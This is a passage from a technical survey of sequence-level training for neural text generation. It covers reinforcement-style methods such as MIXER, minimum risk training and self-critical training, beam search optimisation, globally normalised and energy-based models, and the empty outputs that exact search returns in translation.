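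In translation, scheduled sampling alone gained 2.4 points and MIXER gained 3.0, so training on the metric added little there. In summarisation, scheduled sampling lowered the score, while MIXER raised it by 3.2 points. Ranzato and colleagues also tried a network that reads a weighted mixture of its most probable words, which lets gradients pass from each step to the one before. Trained with a word-level loss, this network did no better than cross-entropy training on translation and worse on the other two tasks.

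MIXER with greedy decoding beat the other methods using beam search on two of the three tasks, and it was at least ten times faster than beam search with a beam of ten.

### Minimum risk training for neural translation

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, developed their method at about the same time. For a source sentence $x$ with reference $y^*$, they sample up to 100 translations from the model, remove duplicates and add the reference. On this set $S(x)$ they minimise

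$$\sum_{y\in S(x)}Q(y\mid x)\,\Delta(y,y^*),\qquad Q(y\mid x)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S(x)}p_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}},$$

where the loss $\Delta$ is usually the negative of a smoothed sentence-level BLEU. In their example, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Moving probability to the best candidate, for instance to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, lowers the risk to −0.83.

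The exponent $\alpha$ flattens the distribution, which would otherwise usually put nearly all the weight on one or two candidates. It had to be tuned carefully, and the best value was 0.005, at which a candidate a billion times as probable as another gets only 11% more weight.

The gradient of the risk shows how the method differs from REINFORCE. With $\bar\Delta$ for the average loss under $Q$, it is

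$$\alpha\sum_{y\in S(x)}Q(y\mid x)\,\big(\Delta(y,y^*)-\bar\Delta\big)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The method uses the average loss of the sampled set as the baseline, so it needs no separate predictor. A gradient descent step raises the probability of candidates with lower-than-average loss and lowers that of the rest.

On Chinese to English, minimum risk training raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five test sets. The gains were much smaller on English to French (from 29.88 to 31.30) and English to German (from 16.45 to 18.02). Shen and colleagues suggest this is because the Chinese data had four references per sentence instead of one, and because Chinese is less closely related to English than French and German are. Two evaluators compared the old and new translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which was which. They preferred the new one in about 54% of cases and the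 old one in about 23%.

### Learned critics and self-critical training

REINFORCE gives every word of a sample the same reward, whether the word helped or hurt. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the critic, to predict the additional score the model can expect after each possible next word. The translation model, or actor, then adjusts the probabilities of all possible next words instead of just the sampled one. The critic can be given the reference because it is used only during training. It has the same role as the oracle in SEARN, but it estimates the value of each word without completing the sentence every time.

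With greedy decoding on German to English, BLEU was 19.33 for maximum likelihood, 20.92 for REINFORCE, 21.66 for actor-critic training and 22.24 for REINFORCE with the critic as its baseline. Bahdanau and colleagues noted that all the methods that use the model's own output strongly regularised the model, which makes such gains hard to interpret. They therefore tested a spelling-correction task with practically unlimited data, where overfitting isn't a concern. On 30-character strings with half the characters corrupted, actor-critic training cut the character error rate from 40.87% to 37.0%. On a large English to French corpus, it added 1.5 BLEU points with greedy decoding but only 0.4 with beam search.

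The critic also made training fragile. It sometimes gave very high values to words the actor almost never chose. The actor also tended to become deterministic, which made its gradient vanish, and Bahdanau and colleagues countered this by adding some of the likelihood loss. A later actor-critic algorithm, in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018), still needed likelihood training before and during the reward phase.

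Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, removed the second network and used the score of the model's greedy output for the same image as the baseline. Training makes a sampled caption more likely if it scores higher than the greedy one and less likely if it scores lower. The baseline takes one extra run of the model, and training directly improves the output of greedy decoding.

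A captioning model scored 90.9 on the CIDEr metric after cross-entropy training, 101.9 with MIXER without a baseline, 104.9 with MIXER and 106.3 with self-critical training. Beam search added 3.1 points to the cross-entropy model's score but nothing to the self-critical model's. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) replaces the greedy score as the baseline with one that reduces gradient noise further.

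### Gains on one metric, losses on another

A model trained on a metric can get better at the metric without getting better at the task. In Ranzato and colleagues' summarisation experiment, training MIXER on ROUGE-2 raised ROUGE-2 from the cross-entropy baseline of 13.01 to 16.22 but lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80. Training on BLEU improved both metrics over the baseline, raising BLEU to 9.32 and ROUGE-2 to 15.1. One possible reason for the difference is that ROUGE-2 as they used it measures only recall, which does not penalise extra words, while BLEU measures precision and penalises short outputs.

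Rennie and colleagues made a fuller comparison, training the same captioning model on each of four metrics and scoring it on all of them.

| Trained on | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 28.6 | 90.9 | 24.1 | 52.3 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 94.4 | 24.6 | 53.9 |
| CIDEr | 31.9 | 106.3 | 25.5 | 54.3 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | 80.5 | 25.9 | 51.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 97.7 | 24.5 | 55.4 |

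Each metric was highest for the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr improved all four metrics, but training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points and lowered CIDEr by 10.4. CIDEr compares short word sequences, and when Rennie and colleagues did not count the end-of-sentence token as a word in the reward, the captions contained trivial fragments such as "with a" and "and a".

Training on a close approximation of the target metric may not give the best score on that metric. Shen and colleagues tried minimum risk training with a sentence-level version of TER, an edit-based error rate for translation. It reduced TER from 60.85 to 53.83, but training on BLEU reduced it to 53.48. Training on TER also left BLEU slightly below that of the maximum-likelihood model. They suspect this is because training scores single sentences while evaluation scores a whole corpus. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*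 (2023) also uses minimum risk training to analyse automatic metrics, by training translation models on them.

### Smaller gains on stronger models

The early experiments used different networks, data and baselines, so their gains are hard to compare. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, tested seven losses on one convolutional network, translating from German to English. Two of the losses work token by token. One of these, label smoothing, trains the model to leave a little probability for every token besides the correct one. The other five compare whole outputs from a set of 16 beam search candidates. Four of these five losses treat the candidate with the highest BLEU as the reference.

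| Loss | What it does | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token likelihood | Raises the probability of the reference's tokens | 31.78 |
| With label smoothing | Same, with less extreme probabilities | 32.23 |
| Max-margin | Puts the best candidate ahead of the model's favourite | 32.55 |
| Multi-margin | Puts the best candidate ahead of all others | 32.59 |
| Sequence likelihood | Raises the best candidate's share of the set's probability | 32.68 |
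| Softmax-margin | Same, with a larger penalty for worse candidates | 32.71 |
| Expected risk | Minimises the average loss over the set | 32.84 |

Each figure is an average of five runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. All the sequence-level losses beat both token-level losses and are within 0.3 points of one another. Edunov and colleagues mixed each sequence-level loss with the label-smoothed likelihood loss. In a separate test with five candidates per sentence, label smoothing alone scored 32.21, the risk loss alone 32.45, and the mixture 32.85, so more than half of the mixture's gain over label smoothing came from adding the likelihood loss to the risk.

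They found that the gain from risk training depends on the starting model. It added 2.75 points to a small recurrent network with a BLEU of 23.93, slightly more than the 2.33 that Wiseman and Rush had reported for training through beam search. The convolutional network in the table gained 0.61. On a large English-to-French corpus, a strong model gained 0.37, and a stronger one with self-attention, the mechanism transformers use, gained 0.2.

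Training was slow because a network must generate its candidates one token at a time. Edunov and colleagues could process sentences 26 times as fast when they generated all candidates once, before training. But this reduced BLEU from 32.85 to 32.44, losing most of the gain over label smoothing, because the stored candidates soon differed from those the current model would produce. They also advise against adding the reference to the candidate set, a practice Shen and colleagues had used. In their experiments, it taught the model to give low probability to nearly everything and slightly more to the reference, which ruined the candidates it generated next.

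Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, studied larger transformer-era systems. They called reinforcement learning unstable, but combined it with monolingual text to set a new record on Chinese to English. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concluded more cautiously from their work that reinforcement learning had trouble improving on recent networks that also train on back-translation, in which a second model translates ordinary text to create extra sentence pairs. It also reports that when Google tried reinforcement learning on its translation system in 2016, BLEU went up but human ratings did not.

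### Does the reward matter?

Gains this small might come from something other than the reward. To test this, Choshen, Fox and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer with REINFORCE twice, once with BLEU as the reward and once with a reward of 1 for every output (*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, 2019). BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with the BLEU reward and to 30.72 with the constant reward.

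A constant reward contains no information about quality, and the gradient it produces is zero on average. It can still change the model, because training uses a limited number of samples. Suppose the most probable next word has a probability of 0.9. Nine times out of ten, the model samples this word, and the update raises its score by an amount proportional to 0.1. Otherwise the model samples another word, and the update lowers the score by an amount proportional to 0.9. These changes cancel on average, but each combination of source sentence and prefix occurs only a few times in training, so most combinations get only the upward updates.

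After reinforcement learning with the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the next-word distribution had fallen from 3.45 to 2.82, so the model had become more certain. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. The same change appears in captioning. For a photograph of a boat in an unusual place, Rennie and colleagues' best models gave their top captions an average probability of about 0.29 per word after cross-entropy training and 0.82 after self-critical training. The captions also differed, since the first mentioned a blue umbrella and only the second mentioned the boat.

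Sharpening cannot fully explain a BLEU gain. Making every distribution sharper in the same proportion would leave greedy output unchanged, because the most probable word would stay the most probable. It could change beam search output, because beam search compares partial sentences by their total probability. Training may also sharpen some distributions more than others.

Choshen and colleagues also tested whether REINFORCE can promote a good word that the model ranks low. They simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, starting from the scores of a real translation model. The target token had a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens a reward of 1, and all others 0. Within 100,000 steps, the target became the most probable token only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability had barely risen after a million steps, which they estimate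 is about as many as a real training run makes. REINFORCE samples from the model, so it seldom samples the low-ranked words it would need to promote. In the real model, when the reference's word was not ranked first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

Minimum risk training gave similar results in the simulation, with less sharpening. Choshen and colleagues also proved that it does not maximise the expected reward, because it normalises the probabilities over the sampled set instead of over all outputs. In their counterexample, three outputs have probabilities $\theta$, $2\theta^2$ and $1-\theta-2\theta^2$ and rewards 1, 0 and 0.5. The expected reward is highest at $\theta=0.25$, but minimum risk training with samples of two outputs converges to about 0.295. The proof is correct, but the error in this example is small, since the expected reward falls only from 0.5625 to about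 0.5605.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, could not reproduce the gain from a constant reward. On German-to-English talks, with a model already trained on the same data, a constant reward raised BLEU from 34.12 to 34.13, and the real reward raised it to 34.24. Subtracting a running average of past rewards from the real reward raised it to 34.40. Raising the sampling temperature roughly halved the sharpening of the model's distribution, but BLEU stayed within a tenth of a point, so the gains did not depend on how sharp the distribution became.

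The reward mattered much more when Kiegeland and Kreutzer took a model trained on a different corpus and adapted it to the talks. A constant reward again gave no improvement on the initial score of 20.35, while the real reward gave 22.62, or 24.53 with the running average subtracted. Minimum risk training reached 27.08. They conclude that the earlier experiments left little room for improvement because the model had already trained on the data used for the rewards.

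The reward in these adaptation tests was BLEU, which requires references. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer trained on the same references by maximum likelihood, the model reached 29.38, higher than with any of the reward methods. They therefore think reward training is mainly useful when people can judge a translation but nobody has written a reference for it.

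## Globally normalised networks and training through beam search, 2004 to 2022

Reward training keeps the softmax, so it does not address label bias. Since 2004, parsing researchers had been building models without a softmax, which score whole outputs and are trained with beam search. In 2016, two groups applied this approach to neural networks.

### When the right answer falls off the beam

A chain CRF can compute its partition function exactly because each score depends only on neighbouring labels. A parser benefits from features that cover larger parts of the tree, but with such features no efficient algorithm can compute the partition function or find the highest-scoring tree. *Incremental Parsing with the Perceptron Algorithm* (Collins and Roark, 2004) therefore used beam search for both training and decoding. The parser reads a sentence word by word, keeps the best partial trees, and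 scores each tree by a weighted sum of its features. The perceptron algorithm needs no partition function to set the weights. It parses a training sentence and, if the result is wrong, adds the correct tree's features to the weights and subtracts those of the predicted tree.

This rule assumes that the search finds the highest-scoring tree, but a beam can drop the correct one early. Suppose the correct sequence is A B and the beam keeps only one candidate. A scores 1 and B adds 5, totalling 6. The wrong first step X scores 2 and its best continuation Y adds 1, totalling 3. The search drops A after one step and returns X Y, even though the model scores A B 3 points higher. The mistake was that A scored less than X, but a correction at the end also changes the weights for B and Y unnecessarily.

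Collins and Roark's remedy, early update, stops the search as soon as the correct partial tree falls out of the beam, updates the weights using the partial trees at that point, and moves on to the next sentence. They found that this made "an enormous difference" to the model's quality, but left the formal justification to future work. A convergence proof followed in 2012. When the correct partial tree falls out, it scores lower than the candidates in the beam, so every update corrects a real error. Their parser reached an F1 score of 86.6, against 86.7 for a generative parser with similar features, and a combination of the two reached 88.8.

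Early update wastes the rest of the sentence. Daumé and Marcu (2005), in *Learning as Search Optimization*, proposed an algorithm, LaSO, that uses all of it:

1. Run beam search on a training input.
2. If no candidate in the beam can still lead to the correct output, add the average features of the correct prefixes to the weights and subtract the average features of the candidates in the beam.
3. Empty the beam, put the correct prefixes in it, and continue the search from there.
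4. If the search finishes with a wrong output, correct the weights in the same way.

On a task that combines tagging words with dividing the sentence into phrases, the standard perceptron had an F1 of 92.5, early update 93.1 and LaSO 94.4, all with a beam of ten. Exact training is possible when the task is only to divide sentences into phrases. A semi-CRF, which labels whole phrases instead of words, took 54 hours to train and scored 92.2. LaSO with the same features and a beam of five took two hours and scored 94.3. The semi-CRF was a weak baseline, though, since an earlier system had reached 94.1.

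Daumé and Marcu also found that the learned weights tend to work best with the beam size used in training. Models trained and run with the same beam size scored 93.9 for a beam of one and 94.3 for a beam of five. Training with one of these sizes and running with the other gave 92.8 in one direction and 90.5 in the other, although the paper's text and table disagree about which is which. Beams of ten or more were nearly interchangeable. They suggest that when a small beam causes many search errors, much of what the model learns is how to avoid them.

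### A neural network normalised over the beam

Andor and colleagues applied the idea to a feed-forward neural network that builds a parse through a series of decisions, two for each word. The network scores each decision, and the score $s$ of a parse is the sum. Exact maximum likelihood would need the partition function over all parses, so they add up only the candidates in the beam:

$$L=-s(d^*_{1:j})+\ln\sum_{d\in B_j}e^{s(d)}.$$

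Here $d^*_{1:j}$ is the correct series of decisions up to step $j$, and $B_j$ contains the partial parses in the beam and the correct partial parse. As in early update, $j$ is the step at which the correct parse falls out of the beam, or the last step if it never does.

Suppose the beam holds three wrong partial parses with scores of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.4, and the correct one has just dropped out with 2.0. The exponentials are 20.1, 12.2, 11.0 and 7.4, so the correct parse has a probability of 0.15 and the loss is 1.93. The gradient raises the correct parse's score in proportion to 0.85 and lowers the other three in proportion to 0.40, 0.24 and 0.22. This removes label bias because the scores of all the continuations of a wrong prefix can fall together, whereas with a softmax at every step, making one continuation less likely makes the others more likely. The method also reduces exposure bias,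 because the wrong parses come from the model's own search. It does not address loss mismatch, because the loss treats all wrong parses alike, however many of their links are correct.

Andor and colleagues first trained all layers except the last with the ordinary local loss. Training with the global loss reached the same accuracy without this pretraining, but much more slowly.

"Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks" (Andor et al., 2016) reports parsing accuracy as the percentage of words linked to the correct governing word. On newspaper text, the locally normalised model scored 92.95 with greedy decoding and 93.59 with a beam of 32, and the global model scored 94.61. Most of the gain came from training the whole network with the global loss. On development data, training only the last layer globally raised the local model's score from 93.32 to 93.45, while training every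 layer raised it to 94.38. The gain in part-of-speech tagging was smaller, with average accuracy over eleven test sets rising from 97.30% to 97.47%.

The effect was much larger when Andor and colleagues removed lookahead, restricting the network to the words read so far. In this setting, locally normalised models are provably less expressive than globally normalised ones.

| Model | Words so far only | With lookahead |
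|---|---|---|
| Local, greedy decoding | 76.96 | – |
| Local, beam search | 81.35 | 93.07 |
| Global, beam search | 93.60 | 94.01 |

Lookahead improved the local model by 11.7 points and the global model by 0.4. The global model without lookahead also beat the local model with it. The global model keeps several parses in the beam and can lower the scores of the wrong ones when a later word rules them out.

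The difference of 0.94 points with lookahead is harder to interpret. Andor and colleagues suspect that label bias causes much of it, which is plausible because their features describe only the words around the current position. But the local model trained only on correct prefixes, while the global model also trained on prefixes containing its own mistakes, so exposure bias could account for part of the difference.

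The third task was to shorten sentences by deleting words. Beam search lowered the local model's F1 score from 78.72 to 75.69, partly because the model sometimes deleted every word. The global model scored 81.41.

### Beam search optimisation

Andor and colleagues worked on tasks with a few dozen possible decisions at each step, while Wiseman and Rush trained a recurrent network through beam search to produce text from a full vocabulary. They removed the softmax to address label bias. The network's raw output for a word is then the score $f$ of the whole prefix ending in that word. This score does not need to be added to earlier scores because the network's hidden state already depends on the earlier words.

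Their loss compares the correct prefix $y_{1:t}$ at each step with the lowest-ranked of the $K$ candidates in the beam, $\hat y^{(K)}_{1:t}$:

$$L=\sum_t \Delta_t\,\big[\,1-f(y_{1:t})+f(\hat y^{(K)}_{1:t})\,\big].$$

The factor $\Delta_t$ is zero if the correct prefix outscores the last candidate in the beam by at least 1. Otherwise it is a positive cost that reflects how bad the wrong candidate is. At the last step, the correct output must instead outscore the best wrong candidate, because the decoder returns only the top-ranked output.

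Suppose the reference is "the ship left the harbour" and the beam holds three candidates. After three words these are "the ship is" with a score of 2.1, "the ship was" with 1.6 and "the ship has" with 1.3, while the correct prefix, "the ship left", scores 0.8. With a cost of 1, the loss at this step is 1 − 0.8 + 1.3 = 1.5. Training raises the score of "the ship left" and lowers that of "the ship has". As in LaSO, the search then discards all three candidates and restarts from the correct prefix.

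The candidates come from the model's own search, which addresses exposure bias. The penalty $\Delta_t$ can be any measure of the quality of a partial output, which addresses loss mismatch. For translation, Wiseman and Rush used one minus the BLEU score of the words since the last restart.

Restarting the beam also saves computation. All candidates since the last restart branch off from the correct prefix, so a single backward pass can collect the gradients for the whole sentence. Wiseman and Rush were surprised that stopping at the first error, as in early update, did not work well, given its success elsewhere.

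Wiseman and Rush's network learned nothing when training began from random weights. They suspect that a loss on whole sequences gives too little signal at that stage, so they pretrained the network with next-word likelihood. They then started with a beam of two and widened it by one every two epochs, because a network that still makes many errors needs the stricter training of a small beam. The final training beam was one wider than the beam intended for decoding, since training only requires the correct prefix to beat the last candidate.

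They used the same network to compare the method with likelihood training on word ordering (restoring a shuffled sentence), parsing and translation. The table gives BLEU for word ordering and translation, and the percentage of correctly linked words for parsing.

| Task | Likelihood, greedy | Beam search optimisation, greedy | Likelihood, beam of 5 | Beam search optimisation, beam of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
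| Word ordering | 25.2 | 28.0 | 29.8 | 33.2 |
| Parsing | 87.33 | 86.91 | 88.53 | 91.00 |
| German to English | 22.53 | 23.83 | 24.03 | 26.36 |

The gains were larger with beam search than with greedy decoding, and greedy parsing got slightly worse. This fits Daumé and Marcu's finding that a model learns to suit the beam it trains with. The parser still scored well below Andor and colleagues' parser, which reached 94.61 with a beam of 32, but it used only the words and none of their engineered features.

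Omitting the softmax also makes it easy to impose rules during training, such as allowing an ordering to use each input word only once. This rule raised the word-ordering score from 33.2 to 34.3. On parsing, requiring the output to be a valid parse raised the score from 91.00 to 91.25.

The translation experiment used the same data as MIXER. The gain with a beam of five was 2.3 BLEU, while MIXER gained 1.7 over its own, weaker baseline. The cost based on BLEU contributed little of the 2.3-point gain. On development data with a beam of five, a model with a constant cost scored 28.21 and one with the BLEU cost scored 28.45. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from changes that address label bias and exposure bias, but the experiment does not show how much came from addressing each.

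Training with a beam was 6.6 to 8.9 times slower than the likelihood baseline. The baseline processed 13,038 tokens a second, compared with 1,985 for a training beam of two and 1,458 for a beam of six.

### Search errors when the model reads the whole input

Goyal and colleagues argue that global normalisation can help translation models, because training through beam search must deal with search errors. Without search errors it might have no advantage, since a translation model is given the whole source sentence before it generates any output, and so a locally normalised one can represent any distribution over translations.

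Suppose a beam of two holds a wrong prefix and a correct one, each with probability 0.1. After the wrong prefix, the model gives one word probability 0.9. After the correct prefix, it gives two good words probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. The new totals are 0.09, 0.05 and 0.04, so the beam keeps the continuation of the wrong prefix and drops one of the good ones. A global model can lower the scores of everything that follows the wrong prefix. A local model can do so only by spreading the prefix's probability so thinly over the vocabulary that no single continuation competes. This disadvantage disappears with exact search, which does not discard prefixes to fit a beam.

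To test this, Goyal and colleagues trained local and global models through beam search in the same way. Choosing the best $K$ candidates has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with weighted averages of the candidates that gradually approach a hard choice. This let them train directly on the number of wrong words.

A global model initialised from an ordinary pretrained model would start at a disadvantage, because softmax training leaves the raw scores nearly arbitrary. So Goyal and colleagues also pretrained "self-normalised" models, with an extra penalty on the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator at each step. This pulls the denominator toward one, so that the raw scores are close to log-probabilities. In translation, the penalty reduced the average logarithm from 24.7 to 0.65 but lowered BLEU by one point.

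They tested German-to-English translation and tagging with 1,284 detailed grammatical categories. One version of the tagger read only the words up to the current one, and the other read the whole sentence. All figures are for beam search.

| Training | Translation (BLEU) | Tagging, words so far (%) | Tagging, whole sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 27.62 | 77.76 | 93.29 |
| then local, through the search | 29.28 | 83.90 | 93.76 |
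| then global, through the search | 26.24 | 83.93 | 93.73 |
| Self-normalised pretraining | 26.63 | 73.83 | 91.94 |
| then local, through the search | 27.71 | 83.35 | 92.78 |
| then global, through the search | 29.27 | 85.50 | 92.63 |

From the self-normalised start, the global translation model beat the local one by 1.56 points. Goyal and colleagues attribute the gap to label bias from inexact search. The global model's translations were also 96% as long as the references, against 92% for the local model's. But a local model from the ordinary start did just as well, with 29.28. The experiment supports their argument that the softmax can hinder training through the search, but it does not show that global normalisation gives a better translation system. They hope that a better starting point would put the global model ahead.

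The tagging results separate label bias from exposure bias more clearly. When the tagger read only the words so far, training the local model through the search from the ordinary start raised its accuracy by six points. Global normalisation added another 1.6 points to the best local result. When the tagger read the whole sentence, the global models were slightly worse than the local ones. Reading the later words helped more than either change, since the best tagger without them was still eight points behind.

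Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing*, studied generating code from a request in plain English, another task in which the model reads the whole input. Their model writes the code as a series of grammar rules. A rule that introduces a variable name has many possible successors, each with a low probability, so a locally normalised model tends to prefer rules that avoid names. Starting from the weights of a pretrained local model, they trained a global model to give the correct program a higher average score per step, by a margin, than the programs in a beam of 20.

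| Data set | Training examples | Measure | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS (flight queries) | 4,473 | exact match | 75.63 | 76.32 |
| CoNaLa (Python snippets) | 2,379 | BLEU | 25.84 | 27.08 |
| Spider (database queries) | 8,695 | exact match | 73.79 | 73.69 |

The models for ATIS and CoNaLa were recurrent networks trained from scratch, while the one for Spider read its input with BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the stronger model learns the next-step probabilities so well that label bias largely disappears. The Spider data set is also larger, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network or the data made the difference. On CoNaLa, reranking the local model's beam with several additional scoring models scored 28.39, higher than global normalisation.

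### Streaming speech recognition

Live captions and voice assistants need speech recognition that processes sound as it arrives, before the whole input is available. Variani, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Global Normalization for Streaming Speech Recognition in a Modular Framework*, tested global normalisation on such a system and computed the partition function exactly.

They made this possible by limiting how much of the recogniser's own output each score can depend on. Each score depends on all the sound so far, through a large neural network, but on at most the last two output characters. Partial transcripts that end in the same two characters therefore get the same scores for their continuations, so the program can merge them, just as the forward recursion of a CRF merges partial sequences with the same last label. Locally normalised recognisers made about as many errors with a two-character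 history as with an unlimited one.

They trained on 960 hours of English speech and changed only the normalisation and the audio available to the network. The table gives the word error rate, in per cent, on the two standard Librispeech test sets.

| Sound available | Normalisation | Clean speech | Harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the current moment | local | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| Up to the current moment | global | 3.8 | 9.5 |
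| Whole utterance | local | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Whole utterance | global | 2.8 | 6.7 |

Global normalisation made no difference when the network received the whole utterance. With only partial input, it removed about half of the resulting extra errors on clean speech and about a third on the harder set. The advantage depends on keeping several candidate transcripts until later audio shows which one is right, so a system that must choose each word immediately would gain less.

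Both models with partial input used correct histories and exact sums in training, so beam search and exposure bias cannot explain the difference between them, though they might explain the differences in the parsing experiments. This comparison is the clearest evidence in this line of work that label bias harms a modern neural network. The global model also trained from scratch, whereas Wiseman and Rush needed pretraining.

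### Models with no input

The expressiveness theorem covers only models with an input, but Ou argues that label bias also affects plain language models, pointing to his corpus, which contains the ungrammatical sentence "Alice like tea". He thinks the usual aim is to model a smoothed version of the data, without its noise, and concedes that the harm from label bias depends on the data and the model.

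His global model, however, has a locally normalised equivalent. It scores only single words and neighbouring pairs, so the probability of a three-word sentence splits into

$$p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\,p(x_3\mid x_2).$$

A locally normalised model that looks at one previous word can represent the global model's distribution exactly if its probabilities can vary by position. The global model gives "Alice likes tea" about 2.1 times the probability of "Tom like tea", a difference of 0.73 in log-probability. A local model can produce nearly the same ratio without global normalisation if it falls back on word frequencies for pairs it has never seen, because "likes" occurs twice in the corpus and "like" once. Ou's local model instead gave all unseen pairs the same small probability.

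The same argument covers any global model of text with a finite partition function. Let $Z(w_{1:t})$ be the summed score of all complete texts that begin with the prefix $w_{1:t}$. Then

$$p(w_t\mid w_{1:t-1})=\frac{Z(w_{1:t})}{Z(w_{1:t-1})}$$

defines an autoregressive model with the same distribution, which extends the equivalence that Chi and Abney's group proved for grammars. The equivalence says only that the right next-token probabilities exist. Each is a ratio of sums over all possible endings, and a network of practical size may not be able to compute them even when it can score a finished text easily.

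### The cost at large vocabularies

Variani and colleagues can compute the sum exactly because their recogniser writes single characters, with 32 possible labels. A history of up to two labels can take 1,057 forms, and each step needs about 68,000 multiplications and as many additions. They call the growth of this number the method's main challenge. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Goyal and colleagues' translation experiment, a history of one token would need about two billion of each per step, and a history of two tokens about 66 trillion. A language model's history is thousands of tokens long, which makes the exact sum infeasible.

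Summing over a beam avoids this growth, but a transformer can then no longer be trained in one pass, because it must build its candidates token by token. Wiseman and Rush measured the slowdown in 2016 on recurrent networks, which already had to read text one token at a time, so the slowdown for a transformer would be larger.

Sampling from a global model is also harder, which is a serious drawback for conversational systems because they generate text by sampling. Drawing the next token requires the ratio of sums given above. Ou surveys the alternatives, Markov chain Monte Carlo and importance sampling, which take outputs from a simpler model and revise or reweight them.

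### Energy-based models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often describe globally normalised models as energy-based models, which assign each output $x$ an energy $E(x)$, low if the output is plausible, and define its probability as $e^{-E(x)}/Z$. The energy is the negative of the total score in the models above. The partition function $Z$ is still the obstacle, since it sums over all possible outputs and changes with every parameter update, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) explains.

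Noise-contrastive estimation avoids the sum by training a classifier to distinguish real text from another model's output. Ou describes its successful use in Electric, a transformer that scores each token using the context on both sides. Electric was better than the language model GPT-2 at choosing among a speech recogniser's candidate transcripts. But Electric scores finished text rather than generating it, and Goyal and colleagues found noise-contrastive estimation unstable for their sequence models.

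For speech synthesis, *Score-Based Training for Energy-Based TTS Models* (2025) uses the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the output, which does not contain $Z$ because $Z$ does not depend on the output. Sound features are continuous, so a program can improve an output by following this gradient, typically over many iterations. Text consists of discrete tokens, so it has no such gradient.

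Other work keeps the autoregressive model and adds an energy term to correct it. *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025) does this for language models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words. It treats next-token prediction as a chain of small, separately normalised energy-based models, which capture short-range consistency but not the coherence of the whole argument. The added energy term favours more coherent continuations.

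*Unified Energy for Invariant and Independent Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) obtains the partition function in closed form. A diffusion language model starts from a masked text and fills in several positions at once, without taking account of how the new tokens fit together. The energy corrects this with the help of an autoregressive model. If $x_t$ is the masked text and $x_s$ the text after some positions are filled in, the partition function depends only on the ratio

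$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{AR}}(x_s\mid x_t)}{p_\theta(x_s\mid x_t)},$$

where $p_{\mathrm{AR}}$ is the autoregressive model and $p_\theta$ the diffusion model. The sum over all complete texts drops out because the autoregressive model's probabilities already add up to one, which local normalisation guarantees.

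## Short, empty and constrained outputs, 2016 to 2026

Most text generators still apply a softmax at every step, and its effects reappear when a decoder searches for the most probable output. A more thorough search can then return a worse output. Each token multiplies the output's probability by a number below one, so an output becomes less probable as it gets longer. Suppose a translation model gives each of the thirty tokens in a good translation a probability of 0.8. The whole translation then has a probability of $0.8^{30}$, or about 0.0012. If the model gives a probability of 0.01 to stopping at once, the empty output is about eight times as probable as the good translation.

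Greedy decoding will not find the empty output, because some word is more probable at the first step than the end-of-sentence token, which has a probability of 0.01. Beam search finds it only if the beam is wide enough to keep the end-of-sentence token alongside more probable partial outputs. If each token of a good translation has a probability of 0.8, the translation is more probable than the empty output only up to a length of 20 tokens.

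### Wide beams and exact search

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) reported that translation quality on eight language pairs peaked at a beam size between 4 and about 30 and then fell, mainly because the translations became shorter. Older statistical systems had typically improved with wider beams. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the problem its popular name, the "beam search curse".

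Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, asked whether the search or the model was at fault. They wrote an algorithm guaranteed to find the model's most probable output. It starts from the output that beam search found and explores the alternatives one branch at a time. Adding a token can only lower an output's probability, so the search abandons a branch as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete output so far. The algorithm is too slow for practical use, but Stahlberg and Byrne ran it on all 2,169 sentences of an English-to-German test set.

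| Search | BLEU | Output length relative to reference | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable output (its mode) was an empty translation. For source sentences longer than 40 tokens, the mode was almost always empty. Beam search did well only because it usually failed to find the mode, and even a beam of 100 failed to find it for 53.6% of sentences. A larger transformer with a BLEU of 31.7 had the problem less often, but its mode was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

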